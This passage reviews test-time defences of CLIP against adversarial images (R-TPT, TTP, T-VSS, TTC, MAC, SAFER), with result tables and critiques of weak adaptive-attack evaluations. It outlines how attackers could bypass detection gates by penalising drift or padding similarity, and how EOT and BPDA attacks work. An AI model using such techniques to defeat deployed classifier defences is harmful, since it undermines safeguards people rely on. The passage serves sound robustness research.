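Suppose there are two classes and two views. The attacked original assigns 99% to the wrong class, and a random view assigns 60% to the right class. Their average favours the wrong class at 69.5%, so TPT pushes both views towards it. R-TPT instead makes each view more confident in the class it already favours. The entropy gradient with respect to the class scores is about twice as large for the uncertain view as for the confident one, so the prompt tends to move towards the right class. But if the attack also makes the random view favour the wrong class, even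 at 60%, the same step strengthens the error.

After one step on the prompt, R-TPT computes its neighbour scores and weights. With N_i as the K nearest neighbours of view i, they are

r_i = (1/K) Σ_{k∈N_i} cos(f_i, f_k)

w_i = exp(r_i / τ_r) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ_r)

The prediction is the class with the largest Σᵢ wᵢ p_c(xᵢ). The constant τ_r sets how sharply the weights differ. T-VSS uses the same rule with τ_r = 0.05, so a view that scores 0.1 higher than another gets about seven times the weight.

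MTA, an earlier method from 2024, looks for agreement among the views without tuning a prompt. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (Hai, Wang and Wei, 2026) describes it as searching for a density peak among the views' features. It uses mean shift, an algorithm that repeatedly moves a point to the average of nearby points until it settles in a dense region. Its designers intended it for natural changes in the data, not attacks, but papers on CLIP defences regularly include it as a baseline.

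### TTP

*TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a check that involves no random draws. It adds a fixed border to the image, an operation written P, and computes the cosine similarity between CLIP's features F before and after, s = cos(F(x), F(P(x))). Padding hardly changes the features of a clean image but changes those of an attacked image a lot. If s is above 0.8, undefended CLIP classifies the original image unchanged. With a black border, the check distinguished clean images from attacked ones with 98.5% accuracy on one version of CLIP.

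For an image that fails the check, TTP draws the random views, keeps the most confident ones and surrounds them with a trainable border, whose pixel values it adjusts in one step to lower the average entropy. Let z and z′ be the features of the suspicious image without and with the fixed border, and zᵢ′ the feature of view i with the trained border. The weights are

sᵢ = cos(zᵢ′, z′) − cos(zᵢ′, z)

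wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

so a view counts for more if it resembles the padded image and differs from the unpadded one. The defence again picks the class with the largest weighted sum of probabilities. This formula has no small constant like τ_r to magnify differences, and a view that scores 0.1 higher gets only about a tenth more weight. The result stays close to a plain average.

The check also gives an adaptive attacker a way to avoid the random views. An image that fools undefended CLIP while keeping s above 0.8 never reaches them, and every step it does go through is deterministic, so ordinary PGD would be enough, with a penalty added to the loss whenever s drops too low. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) used such a penalty to attack the detector in its own CLIP defence, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.6% to 27.2%, although the attack did not account for the correction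 that follows the detector.

### T-VSS

T-VSS corrects the features in a direction it estimates from the differences between the views, and leaves the image and the prompt unchanged.

1. Encode all 64 views and subtract the original's feature f₀ from each of the others. The differences fᵢ − f₀ form the rows of a matrix R.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to R. This finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the differences each one accounts for. Keep the smallest number m of directions that covers 90% of the total squared size, as the columns of V_m.
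3. Add one shared correction Δ = V_m α to every view and rescale: f̃ᵢ = (fᵢ + Δ) / ‖fᵢ + Δ‖. The m coefficients in α start at zero.
4. Take one optimiser step on α to reduce Σᵢ wᵢ H(p(f̃ᵢ)), with weights from the neighbour rule and K = 5.
5. Choose the class with the largest Σᵢ wᵢ p_c(f̃ᵢ).

Very few directions suffice for attacked images. The average m over eight datasets was 1.8 for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and 5.7 for ResNet-50, compared with about 13 for clean images. A plausible explanation is that the attack moves the original image's feature much further than the features of its views, so most of the differences point back in the same direction.

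The correction raised average accuracy on ViT-B/16 from 38.4% to 45.8% against attacks that ignored the defence, whereas the same number of randomly chosen directions gave 38.2%. The neighbour weights added only 0.1 points on ViT-B/16 and 0.4 on ResNet-50. Consistency selection, in the narrow sense of trusting views that agree, therefore contributed little to T-VSS even in the setting that suits it best.

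### Results when the attacker ignores the defence

All three papers base their main results on adversarial images computed against undefended CLIP. Jang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with seven PGD steps and a budget of 1/255. They attacked ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, transformers that process an image as a grid of small patches, with 100 steps and a budget of 4/255. The step size was always a quarter of the budget. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, averaged over eight datasets.

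| Method | ResNet-50, 1/255 | ViT-B/16, 4/255 | ViT-L/14, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 53.2% / 0.4% | 61.4% / 0.0% | 69.1% / 0.0% |
| Plain average of views | 50.6% / 40.4% | 58.4% / 31.8% | 66.6% / 42.5% |
| MTA | 54.1% / 28.8% | 62.3% / 27.4% | 69.1% / 39.9% |
| R-TPT | 53.7% / 45.2% | 61.1% / 39.9% | 68.4% / 49.6% |
| TTP | 53.1% / 38.1% | 61.2% / 42.9% | 68.9% / 51.6% |
| T-VSS | 52.2% / 48.5% | 60.4% / 45.8% | 68.1% / 53.8% |

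Sheng and colleagues' own averages for R-TPT are a little higher, because their column for aircraft images repeats the clean accuracy as robust accuracy.

Most of the gain comes from averaging the views with equal weights. Tuning the prompt without averaging the final predictions, as TPT does, left 1.5% accuracy on ResNet-50 and 0.0% on ViT-B/16. MTA did worse under attack than the plain average on all three networks, despite better clean accuracy. It is less clear how many views R-TPT needs. Sheng and colleagues report a loss of one point on a dataset of human actions from cutting 64 views to 16, while *SS-TPT* (Kim and Um, 2026) reports a loss of over 10% on everyday objects from cutting 63 to 15.

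AutoAttack did not change the results much for R-TPT or T-VSS. Jang and colleagues ran it with ViT-B/16 on Flower102 (flower species) and DTD (textures).

| Method | Flower102, PGD | Flower102, AutoAttack | DTD, PGD | DTD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 44.6% | 39.2% | 32.8% | 32.4% |
| TTP | 47.2% | 26.7% | 36.0% | 22.3% |
| T-VSS | 50.6% | 45.1% | 37.4% | 33.3% |

TTP lost the most, perhaps because AutoAttack leaves more images close enough to their padded versions to pass the 0.8 check. AutoAttack is a better optimiser than PGD, but here it attacked undefended CLIP rather than the defended model, and a perturbation that fits undefended CLIP more closely need not survive a crop any better. *ReACT-CLIP*, a defence paper from August 2026, still computes its 100-step PGD, C&W and AutoAttack checks on undefended CLIP.

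Two tables in the T-VSS paper show how much this choice can matter. Both include TeCoA, a version of CLIP trained on attacked images, with the same architecture, budget and clean accuracy (33.4%). TeCoA's robust accuracy is 32.2%, barely below its clean accuracy, in the table comparing training-time and test-time defences, but only 12.3% in the table where it is the base model for the test-time defences. The attacked images were probably generated against ordinary CLIP in the first table and against TeCoA itself in the second. Sheng and colleagues, who published both comparisons earlier, remark that robust models produce harder adversarial images. T-VSS's narrow lead over the best training-time defence in the first table (41.0% against 40.2%) is therefore weak evidence of which approach is more robust.

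Some defences classify attacked images better than clean ones. On ResNet-50, T-VSS got 18.0% of clean aircraft images right and 20.3% of attacked ones. Jang and colleagues also tested DBD, a rival defence that estimates a single correction direction from transformed views, on everyday objects with another version of CLIP. It scored 90.4% on clean images and 98.8% on attacked ones. This can happen because PGD uses the true label to push an image away from its class, so a defence that recovers the direction of the push also recovers information about the label. An attacker who knew about the correction would not leave that information in the image.

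Comparisons under C&W, DeepFool and FGSM are even less reliable. Two later papers repeat Sheng and colleagues' R-TPT figures for these attacks unchanged, but Jang and colleagues label them ViT-B/16 and Hai and colleagues label them ViT-B/32, so at least one label must be wrong.

### Results when the attacker goes through the whole defence

In an appendix on limitations, Jang and colleagues attack R-TPT, TTP and T-VSS with PGD and EOT. At every attack step, the defence draws 63 new views of the current image, adapts, and makes its weighted prediction. The attacker then backpropagates the loss through the adaptation and the views to the pixels. Each gradient comes from one pass, so K = 1 in the EOT formula, although that pass contains 63 random views. The table compares the results with those for the defence-oblivious PGD attack.

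| Network | Method | Flower102, oblivious | Flower102, EOT-PGD | DTD, oblivious | DTD, EOT-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | R-TPT | 44.6% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 2.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | TTP | 47.2% | 0.9% | 36.0% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | T-VSS | 50.6% | 4.0% | 37.4% | 7.2% |
| ResNet-50 | R-TPT | 51.9% | 25.8% | 33.5% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-50 | TTP | 35.2% | 1.5% | 25.9% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50 | T-VSS | 54.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% | 26.7% |

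On ViT-B/16, the adaptive attack reduces accuracy to almost zero. R-TPT's accuracy on Flower102 was 39.2% under AutoAttack and 0.0% once the attacker took the defence into account. Noisy or wrong gradients can only weaken an attack, so they cannot explain results this low. The attacker found perturbations for these images that work across nearly all the random views, without knowing which views the defence would draw at test time.

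R-TPT's design may help the attacker. Once the perturbation has moved most of the 64 features in a similar direction, the neighbour weights would shift the prediction towards the wrong class, and entropy minimisation would increase confidence in that class. This is a conjecture, because Jang and colleagues did not measure the weights under the adaptive attack.

### Why ResNet-50 looks more robust

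On ResNet-50, T-VSS kept 40.1% accuracy on Flower102, about two thirds of its clean accuracy. The attacks on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 were probably very different, so the results are weak evidence that random views protect convolutional networks but not transformers. The appendix does not restate the budget or the number of steps, but the main experiments used 1/255 and seven steps for ResNet-50 and 4/255 and 100 steps for ViT-B/16. If those settings carried over, the network, the budget and the number of steps all changed at once.

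The smaller budget surely helps the defence, because a perturbation has to work under many crops and rotations, and Athalye and colleagues found that wider ranges of transformation generally require larger perturbations. Wang and colleagues' results for R-TPT on ViT-B/16 give a rough idea of the effect on a single network. Under defence-oblivious PGD, its average accuracy over 16 datasets was 51.2% at 1/255 and about 35% at 4/255 (weighting their four groups by size). The difference seems smaller for Flower102 and DTD, where Wang and colleagues measured 48.8% and 36.2% at 1/255, about four points above Sheng and colleagues' results at 4/255. However, none of these attacks targeted the views, and the budget probably matters more to an attacker who has to fool many views at once.

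Even a budget of 1/255 reduced the accuracy of undefended ResNet-50 to 0.4% and, under the adaptive attack, that of TTP to 1.5% and 4.4%. TTP may have failed because its padding check gives an attacker a way to avoid the random views, a weakness that R-TPT and T-VSS don't share.

The length of the attack on ResNet-50 is a more serious concern. It has only seven steps, each a quarter of the budget, so a pixel needs four steps in the same direction to reach its limit, and any step the other way takes another step to undo. On ViT-B/16, 100 steps allow a total movement of 25 times the budget. The ResNet-50 attacker would have seen 441 random views in total, and the ViT-B/16 attacker 6,300. Seven steps are plenty against undefended ResNet-50, where every gradient is exact, but attackers of random defences have needed many more. Gao and colleagues used 50 to 200 steps against simple random rotations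 and resizing, and Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than a thousand against a strong mixture of transforms. Each gradient here averages 63 views, so it is less noisy than in those single-view attacks and seven steps may go further, but the appendix doesn't show that accuracy had stopped falling.

Parts of the defence also provide poor gradients. R-TPT and T-VSS adapt with a single step of the Adam optimiser or its variant AdamW, which divide each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step, that estimate is the component's own size, so each coefficient in T-VSS moves up or down by almost exactly the learning rate of 0.1. Like rounding, this update has a slope close to zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who differentiates it exactly learns almost nothing about how the image affects the size of the step. Posterising, choosing how many directions T-VSS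 keeps and applying the 0.8 threshold in TTP also produce jumps, and it is unclear from the appendix whether the attack used BPDA for any of these operations. The attack on ViT-B/16 worked anyway, so they do not make an attack impossible, but they could still hinder one of only seven steps.

The gap between R-TPT and T-VSS raises the same suspicion. The two draw their views identically and weight them by the same kind of score, yet on ResNet-50 and Flower102 their accuracies differ by about two points under the defence-oblivious attack and by 14 under the adaptive one. The correction in T-VSS may make it more robust, or may only be harder to differentiate. A quick check would be to compute adversarial images against R-TPT, or against a plain average of the views, and test T-VSS on them. If its accuracy fell below 40.1%, the direct attack on T-VSS was too weak. Jang and colleagues do not report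 such a test.

Some evidence suggests that the networks really do differ. Jang and colleagues measured how an attack on undefended CLIP shifts the features of each view. The shifts in different views had an average cosine similarity of 0.31 on ResNet-50 and 0.50 on ViT-B/16. If one perturbation pushes ResNet-50's views in more varied directions, an attacker will find it harder to fool them all together, and some accuracy could survive even a perfect attack, as in the toy example with three transforms. But these measurements have the same problem of using the weaker attack for ResNet-50 and the stronger one for ViT-B/16. Also, nobody had optimised the perturbations across views.

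The smaller budget and the short attack look like the better explanation for most of the gap, but the published results are not enough to confirm this. The ResNet-50 figures are probably loose upper bounds. Running a few hundred steps on ResNet-50 at 1/255, and attacking ViT-B/16 at the same budget, would distinguish between the explanations. Uneven settings are common in this literature. Hai and colleagues list one PGD step for ResNet-50 and 100 for the transformers, while Kim and Um, who also attack their own counterattack defence adaptively, use ten steps and 100 steps respectively.

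Jang and colleagues report neither a shared-seed attack nor a larger EOT sample. This hardly matters for ViT-B/16, because accuracy is already close to zero and an ideal attacker who knew the draws could only lower it. A shared-seed run would be useful on ResNet-50 because it would remove the sampling noise. If seven steps then brought T-VSS close to zero, the redrawn views would be the reason for the 40.1% accuracy, either because they block the attack or because they add noise to its gradients. If accuracy stayed near 40%, the cause would have to be the budget, the number of steps or the missing gradients. Using more passes per step would show whether noise was limiting the attack. The effect may be small, because each pass already averages over 63 random views, which makes the prediction depend less on the seed.

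### What the three-seed test measures

Jang and colleagues also ran T-VSS with three random seeds. The standard deviation of average robust accuracy was 0.2 points on ViT-B/16 and 0.1 on the three other networks they tested. They conclude that the method is not sensitive to the random generation of views and that their gains did not come from a lucky run.

The second conclusion is fair, but the attacker in this test computed the images on undefended CLIP, ignoring the defence's random draws. The test therefore measures only how much accuracy varies against such an attack when the defence redraws its views. An adaptive attacker changes the perturbation, and rerunning the defence with more seeds on the same images cannot show the effect of that change. T-VSS on ViT-B/16 averaged 45.8% with a deviation of 0.2 in this test, but fell to 4.0% and 7.2% on the two datasets in the adaptive test.

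Individual predictions can be unstable even when the deviation is small, because errors largely cancel out in the average. The eight datasets contain about 33,500 test images. If the defence classified each image correctly with probability one half, independently at each run, the average over the datasets would still have a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points.

If the individual predictions are stable, that helps the attacker, because a perturbation that works on one set of 64 views will usually work on another.

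## Counterattacks on several views: TTC and MAC

Another family of CLIP defences needs only one or two views, because it also alters the image before classifying it. The defender runs a small attack on the incoming image, called a counterattack, to push it away from where the attacker left it. Random changes to the image serve mainly to test whether it needs a counterattack.

### TTC

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced the test-time counterattack, or TTC. The defender doesn't know the correct label and so cannot simply reverse the attack. TTC instead looks for the perturbation that moves the image's embedding as far as possible from where it lies now:

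δ_ttc = argmax ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_ttc

Here f is CLIP's image encoder, x is the image as received and ε_ttc is 4/255. TTC takes two PGD steps, or five against stronger attacks, and averages the perturbations from all steps, giving more weight to later steps.

The same push ruins clean images. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, measured a clean accuracy of 21.3% when TTC counterattacked every image, compared with 76.1% for undefended CLIP. TTC therefore has a gate. It adds weak random noise n to the image and measures how far the embedding moves in proportion to its length:

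τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Xing and colleagues found that weak noise moves the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones, an effect they call false stability. TTC measures this movement as τ. If τ is below 0.2, TTC counterattacks. Otherwise it adds only the random noise.

In TTC's threat model, the attacker has full access to CLIP's weights and gradients but does not know what the defender does at test time, so the attack is not adapted to the defence. Under ten-step PGD, TTC raised average accuracy over 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2% at a budget of 1/255, and from 0.1% to 20.6% at 4/255. Clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8% with the two-step version and to 56.0% with the five-step one. Random noise of the same size, without the counterattack, gave only 3.9% robust accuracy at 1/255.

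The same comparison includes test-time transformation ensembling with nine views, which reached 33.3% at 1/255. Its standard deviation over three runs was 4.0 points, against 0.02 for TTC. If it used the same random crops for every image in a run, as is usual with this method, their effect on accuracy would not have averaged out across images, whereas the effect of TTC's noise does because TTC draws new noise for each image.

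Raising the gate's threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 increased robust accuracy at 1/255 from 18.1% to 44.5% but reduced clean accuracy from 61.5% to 47.8%. Other teams' results for TTC at 4/255 vary even more. On the same eight datasets, Kim and Um measured 4.3% robust accuracy and Malik and colleagues measured 69.7%, both with 100-step PGD against undefended CLIP. Both teams used ViT-L/14, but their networks were trained on different data, and Malik and colleagues also tuned the gate.

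TTC uses the same random noise to test the image and to start the counterattack. A larger counterattack budget therefore makes images look less stable, and can prevent the counterattack. When Kim and Um doubled the budget from 4/255 to 8/255, TTC's accuracy fell on all three transformers they tested, possibly for this reason.

Xing and colleagues accept that an adaptive attack could break TTC, and write one out in an appendix. The attacker maximises the classification loss on the counterattacked image, and approximates the counterattack by a single gradient step from a random start δ⁰:

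x + δ_ttc(x) ≈ x + δ⁰ + η ∇_δ ‖f(x + δ⁰) − f(x)‖

where η is the step size. They publish no results for it. *ATAC* does report adaptive attacks on TTC at 4/255, and TTC lost most of its robustness. One attack reduces the distance between the embeddings of the attacked image and its counterattacked version, presumably so that the counterattack achieves little. The other increases that distance along with the classification loss, to keep the gate from triggering a counterattack. An image that avoids the counterattack receives only random noise, which left 0.06% accuracy at 4/255 in Xing and colleagues' own tests.

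### MAC

Kim and Um blame TTC's weakness under strong attacks on its reliance on the original attacked image and on an unreliable gate. Their defence is called multi-view guided adaptive counterattack (MAC).

1. Keep the original image as v₀ and make one random view, v₁. The random transform always rotates the image by up to 5°, shifts it by up to 4% and rescales it by up to 8%. It also applies slight blur, noise and colour jitter, each with a probability of one half.
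2. Find a counterattack perturbation δᵢ for each view by maximising ‖f(v + δ) − f(v)‖_F subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ 8/255. Here v holds both views, and the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The search takes four steps from a random start.
3. Transform each view again with a fresh random draw T′ᵢ and measure its corruption degree, dᵢ = ‖f(T′ᵢ(vᵢ)) − f(vᵢ)‖ / ‖f(vᵢ)‖.
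4. Turn this into a weight between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function: wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(dᵢ − 0.7) / 0.01)).
5. Form the corrected views vᵢ + wᵢδᵢ, average their similarities to each class description, and choose the class with the highest average.

The two views interact less than the name suggests. Each has its own perturbation, so the objective in step 2 splits into two separate counterattacks, and the views are combined only in the final average. The weighting is also nearly binary, rising from 12% at a corruption degree of 0.68 to 88% at 0.72. If an embedding keeps its length, a corruption degree of 0.7 means that its cosine similarity to the original embedding has dropped to about 0.76, a large change for such a mild transform.

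MAC counterattacks images whose embeddings move a lot when the image is altered, whereas TTC counterattacks those whose embeddings move little. Malik and colleagues explain how both can work. They measured how far CLIP's embeddings moved, which they call drift, under increasing amounts of noise. Attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones under weak noise but much more under strong noise. Sufficiently strong rotations, shifts and colour changes also made attacked images drift more than clean ones. In their interpretation, an attack leaves the image in a small, isolated region of the embedding space, and weak noise is not enough to move it out.

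### Results under ordinary and adaptive attacks

The table gives average robust accuracy over ten datasets for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. PGD, AutoAttack and DI²-FGSM had a budget of 4/255, and Kim and Um ran PGD for 100 steps. Undefended CLIP scored 0.1% or less against every attack in the table.

| Method | PGD | AutoAttack | DI²-FGSM | Attack built for MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 37.5% | 43.4% | 20.8% | 36.2% |
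| MTA | 25.8% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 29.8% |
| TTC | 6.8% | 8.4% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| MAC | 45.2% | 47.4% | 21.3% | 17.5% |

MAC has a clean accuracy of 58.7%. It keeps about three quarters of that under ordinary PGD and less than a third under the adaptive attack.

The adaptive attack is a fresh-seed attack with the same budget, step size and number of steps as the ordinary PGD attack. At each step, the attacker draws new views of the current image, runs MAC on them and computes the loss of the averaged prediction. Kim and Um describe this as EOT, apparently with one draw per step. Since MAC makes only one random view per draw, 100 steps cover 100 random views, far fewer than in Jang and colleagues' attacks on ViT-B/16. The attacker computes the gradient with BPDA, treating all of MAC as the identity, as if the image reached CLIP unchanged.

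The last column cannot be used to rank the four methods, because the attack was designed for only one of them. R-TPT's 36.2% is twice MAC's score, but R-TPT's accuracy fell almost to zero when Jang and colleagues attacked it directly on ViT-B/16. Kim and Um point out that MAC remains more robust than TTC under the adaptive attack. However, both figures are upper bounds, and an attack built for TTC or a better attack on MAC could lower the corresponding figure.

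### Why 17.5% is probably too high

On the backward pass, the identity may be a reasonable approximation of MAC's counterattack, which changes no pixel by more than 8/255, but not of its random transform. A 4% shift moves everything in a 224-pixel image by up to nine pixels, and rotation and rescaling add to that near the edges. The attacker then applies each pixel's gradient from the shifted view to the pixel with the same coordinates in the original, while the gradient from the unshifted view still goes to the right pixels. The attacker therefore gets good information about the unshifted view and something close to noise about the shifted one, much like the attacker in the toy example who tunes a perturbation to T₁ alone.

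Exact gradients through the random transform would avoid this. They made Sitawarin and colleagues' attack on BaRT clearly stronger than the identity approximation did. The difference could be larger or smaller for MAC, which uses milder transforms and keeps the original image as one of its two views.

The identity gradient also omits how the weights wᵢ change with the image. MAC corrects a view only if its corruption degree dᵢ is around 0.7 or more, so a perturbation that fools CLIP while keeping dᵢ low would leave the views almost uncorrected. An exact gradient would not help the attacker much in finding one, because the sigmoid is nearly flat except close to the threshold. The usual solution is to add dᵢ itself to the attack's objective as a penalty. For most of MAC's transforms, dᵢ is a smooth function of the image, so the attacker can differentiate it without modelling the counterattack.

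The results for DI²-FGSM suggest that the adaptive attack is weak. DI²-FGSM targets undefended CLIP and uses no information about MAC, but it randomly resizes and pads the image on about half of its steps so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. That alone reduced MAC's accuracy to 21.3%, less than four points above its accuracy under the attack designed for MAC. MAC's lead over R-TPT also shrank from 7.7 points to 0.5.

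The other rows of the table support the same conclusion. Compared with ordinary PGD, the images built for MAC lowered R-TPT's accuracy by only 1.3 points and raised MTA's by four, while DI²-FGSM lowered them by 16.7 and 11.3 points. A perturbation that still works after random rotations and shifts should also do well against the crops and shifts in R-TPT and MTA, so the adaptive attack seems to have found perturbations that suit MAC's counterattack but don't stay effective when the view changes.

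Noise and a short run may have weakened the attack further. Kim and Um used one restart and do not report whether accuracy had stopped falling after 100 steps. They also do not report a shared-seed test. Such a test would remove the sampling noise, but with the identity gradient the attacker would still apply gradients to the wrong pixels, so high accuracy could be due to bad gradients.

A better test would use exact gradients through the random transform and replace only the counterattack with the identity in the backward pass. It would also use several random draws per step and include a penalty on the corruption degree. The computation should be manageable, since Kim and Um report that MAC takes 0.14 seconds per image, compared with 6.73 seconds for R-TPT. A thousand passes through MAC would take a little over two minutes per image, excluding the time to compute gradients.

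### What happens without rotations and shifts

Kim and Um also removed each kind of random change from MAC in turn and repeated the ordinary PGD test.

| Version of MAC | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 58.7% | 45.2% |
| Without colour jitter | 58.6% | 44.9% |
| Without noise | 58.4% | 44.7% |
| Without blur | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Without rotation, shift and rescaling | 58.6% | 6.0% |

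Almost all of MAC's measured robustness depends on geometric transforms. Kim and Um conclude that these are essential both for making the views and for estimating corruption, but their other results suggest that the estimate matters much more. Going from one view to two improves robust accuracy by only about five points, so MAC with the original image alone must score around 40%. Losing a useful second view therefore cannot explain the 39-point drop when geometric transforms are removed. More likely, blur, noise and colour jitter rarely raise the corruption degree to the 0.7 threshold, so MAC stops counterattacking. That threshold was probably too high for the reduced set of transforms, and a lower one might have recovered some of the loss. Removing the geometric transforms from only the views, or only the corruption estimate, would settle this.

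Either way, MAC depends on a mismatch between attack and test. If the attacker optimises the perturbation for only one exact alignment of the pixels, it stops working properly when the defence moves them. The embedding then moves a long way, and MAC classifies the image as attacked. An attacker can remove the mismatch by including small rotations and shifts in the optimisation. If the perturbation keeps the embedding near the same wrong place under all of them, the corruption degree stays low and MAC does not intervene.

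Such perturbations may not exist within 4/255 for most images. Jang and colleagues' attack on ViT-B/16 found perturbations that kept the label wrong across much harsher views, but here the attacker also needs the embedding to move little between views, and an embedding can move a long way while staying closest to a wrong class. Still, the random rotation and shift account for 39 of MAC's 45 points under ordinary PGD, and the adaptive attack's gradient was least suitable for this part of the defence, so the 17.5% is a loose upper bound.

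### Self-Calibrated Consistency

TTC pushes the embedding away from its current position without regard to where it ends up, which may be near another wrong class. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, give the counterattack a target. The defender first runs a short TTC counterattack, then makes two views of the result using a horizontal flip and weak Gaussian noise. Averaging the predictions for these views gives a provisional label ŷ and a probability q_k for each class k. After sharpening the probabilities to favour the leading classes, the defender combines the class descriptions t_k into a target t_soft = Σ_k q_k t_k. A new counterattack then maximises

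4 · [ cos(f(x + δ), t_soft) − max_{k≠ŷ} cos(f(x + δ), t_k) ] + ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

The bracketed expression rewards moving towards the target and away from the strongest competing class. The last term is TTC's objective. Unlike MAC, TTC finds a single perturbation for the image before making the final two views. It then averages the class scores of those views.

Over the same 16 datasets as TTC, MAC reached 51.7% robust accuracy at 1/255 and 27.9% at 4/255, with clean accuracy slightly above 60% in both cases. Most of the improvement at 1/255 came from the views. Robust accuracy was 39.2% with neither addition, 39.8% with the target alone and 48.0% with the views alone.

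Liu and colleagues say they use "white-box and adaptive attacks", but the attacks they report are PGD and C&W, and the attacker has no access to the test-time operations. By the definition used here, they did not test the defence adaptively. Like T-VSS on aircraft, the defence seems to benefit from information left by the attack. On PCAM, a two-class dataset of tissue images, it classified 70.0% of attacked images correctly but only 54.4% of clean ones.

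An adaptive attacker would probably aim at the provisional label. If the model assigns both early views to the wrong class, the defender builds the target from that class and moves the image towards it. The random changes offer little protection because there are only two views, one of them a mirror image that the attacker can include exactly in the attack, and the noise has a standard deviation of only about 6/255.

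### High-noise drift gating

Malik and colleagues use their finding about strong noise to build a better test for when to run existing defences. They add uniform noise of up to 24/255 to the image and measure the distance between its normalised embeddings with and without the noise. If the distance exceeds 0.85, they run the full defence. Otherwise they use undefended CLIP, so a clean image usually needs just one extra pass through the encoder.

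In defence-oblivious tests with PGD at 4/255, replacing TTC's gate with this one raised clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2%, while robust accuracy hardly changed (69.7% and 69.6%). The new gate skipped the counterattack on about 90% of clean images. Strong noise alone was also a surprisingly good defence against these attacks. Adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every image, with no counterattack, gave 60.5% robust accuracy. The attacked images were evidently fragile, as in the 2017 tests of random resizing.

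The difference in drift between clean and attacked images largely disappeared in two versions of CLIP trained on attacked images. Malik and colleagues take this as support for their idea that attacks on ordinary CLIP end up in small, unstable regions. This doesn't show that every successful attack on ordinary CLIP must end up in one. They varied the attack's budget and loss, but none of the attacks they describe was optimised to keep the drift low.

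Their main evaluation assumes that the attacker does not know about the defence. They consider this appropriate because the gate uses the noise only to detect attacks, while the defences work on the original image. But the gate has the same weakness as TTP's padding check, because an image that fools undefended CLIP and keeps its drift below 0.85 skips the defence. An attacker could look for such images by averaging over the strong noise and penalising drift, without differentiating the counterattack.

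The paper does list a result for EOT-PGD, the name Jang and colleagues use for their adaptive attack. TTC with the new gate scored 70.4%, averaged over clean and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy was 73.2%, so robust accuracy must have been about 67.6%, only two points lower than under ordinary PGD. According to the general set-up, Malik and colleagues computed their adversarial images on undefended CLIP, which has no random draws to average over. The EOT in this test therefore probably did not include the gate or the counterattack, so the 67.6% is probably weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows about them.

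## SAFER: dropping the view that agrees least

The CLIP defences also tune prompts, steer features or alter the image, so it is hard to tell how much agreement between views contributes. Koziak and Guo propose SAFER, a defence that does little more than choose and weight views. They test it alongside a plain average of the same views, under both an ordinary and an adaptive attack, so the effect of selecting views can be separated from that of averaging them.

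SAFER (Stochastic Augmentation Framework for Enhanced Robustness) is an add-on for test-time adaptation, in which a deployed network keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it receives. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), an influential method of this kind, normalises the network's internal features using the mean and spread of the current batch of images, then takes a gradient step on a few scale and shift parameters to make the predictions more confident. Attacked images can therefore distort the batch statistics and the updates as well as their own predicted labels, and the damage carries over to later batches.

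### How SAFER scores its views

SAFER keeps the original image and makes four random views of it. Each random view goes through at most three operations, one of which must be a Gaussian blur or a filter that removes high frequencies. The other possible operations include noise, colour inversion, contrast changes, rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 20%, so these views are much more distorted than MAC's.

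1. Encode all five views of every image in the batch. For each view separately, standardise every feature by subtracting its batch mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Score view v by its average correlation with the other four, where z̃ is a standardised feature, d the number of features and B the number of images in the batch: r_v = (1/4) Σ_{u≠v} (1/dB) Σₖ Σ_b z̃_{b,k}⁽ᵛ⁾ z̃_{b,k}⁽ᵘ⁾
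3. Replace negative scores with zero: ρ_v = max(r_v, 0).
4. Drop the view with the lowest ρ_v and divide the remaining scores by their sum to get the weights w_v.
5. Choose the class with the largest Σ_v w_v p_v(c). Tent then takes its gradient step on this pooled prediction instead of the prediction for the original image.

Koziak and Guo assume that smoothing weakens the perturbation in every random view, so that it remains mainly in the original. The original should then disagree with the other four views, which is why the rule drops exactly one. In one of their examples, the attacked original image of a horse gets the lowest score, while higher-scoring random views give the right label. If more than one view still carries the perturbation, they expect the lower weights to limit the damage. The neighbour weights in R-TPT rely on a similar idea.

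However, SAFER computes its scores over the whole batch, normally 64 images, and applies the same five weights to every image. The rule therefore cannot drop the original of an attacked image while keeping the original of a clean image in the same batch. If SAFER also draws the operations separately for each image, as the paper's notation implies, the four random views are statistically alike and their scores should differ only by chance. The rule's main effect is then to keep or drop the originals for the whole batch.

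### Results when the attacker uses another network

PACS contains images of seven kinds of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Koziak and Guo train a ResNet-18 network on three styles and test it on the fourth. Their attacker cannot see the defended network, but trains a substitute on similar labelled images and runs 20 PGD steps on it with a budget of 8/255. This attacker is weaker than the defence-oblivious ones in the CLIP papers, who had the defender's own network. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four styles.

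| Added to Tent | No images attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Blur | 85.1% | 58.5% | 37.6% |
| Low-pass filter | 83.6% | 73.2% | 65.9% |
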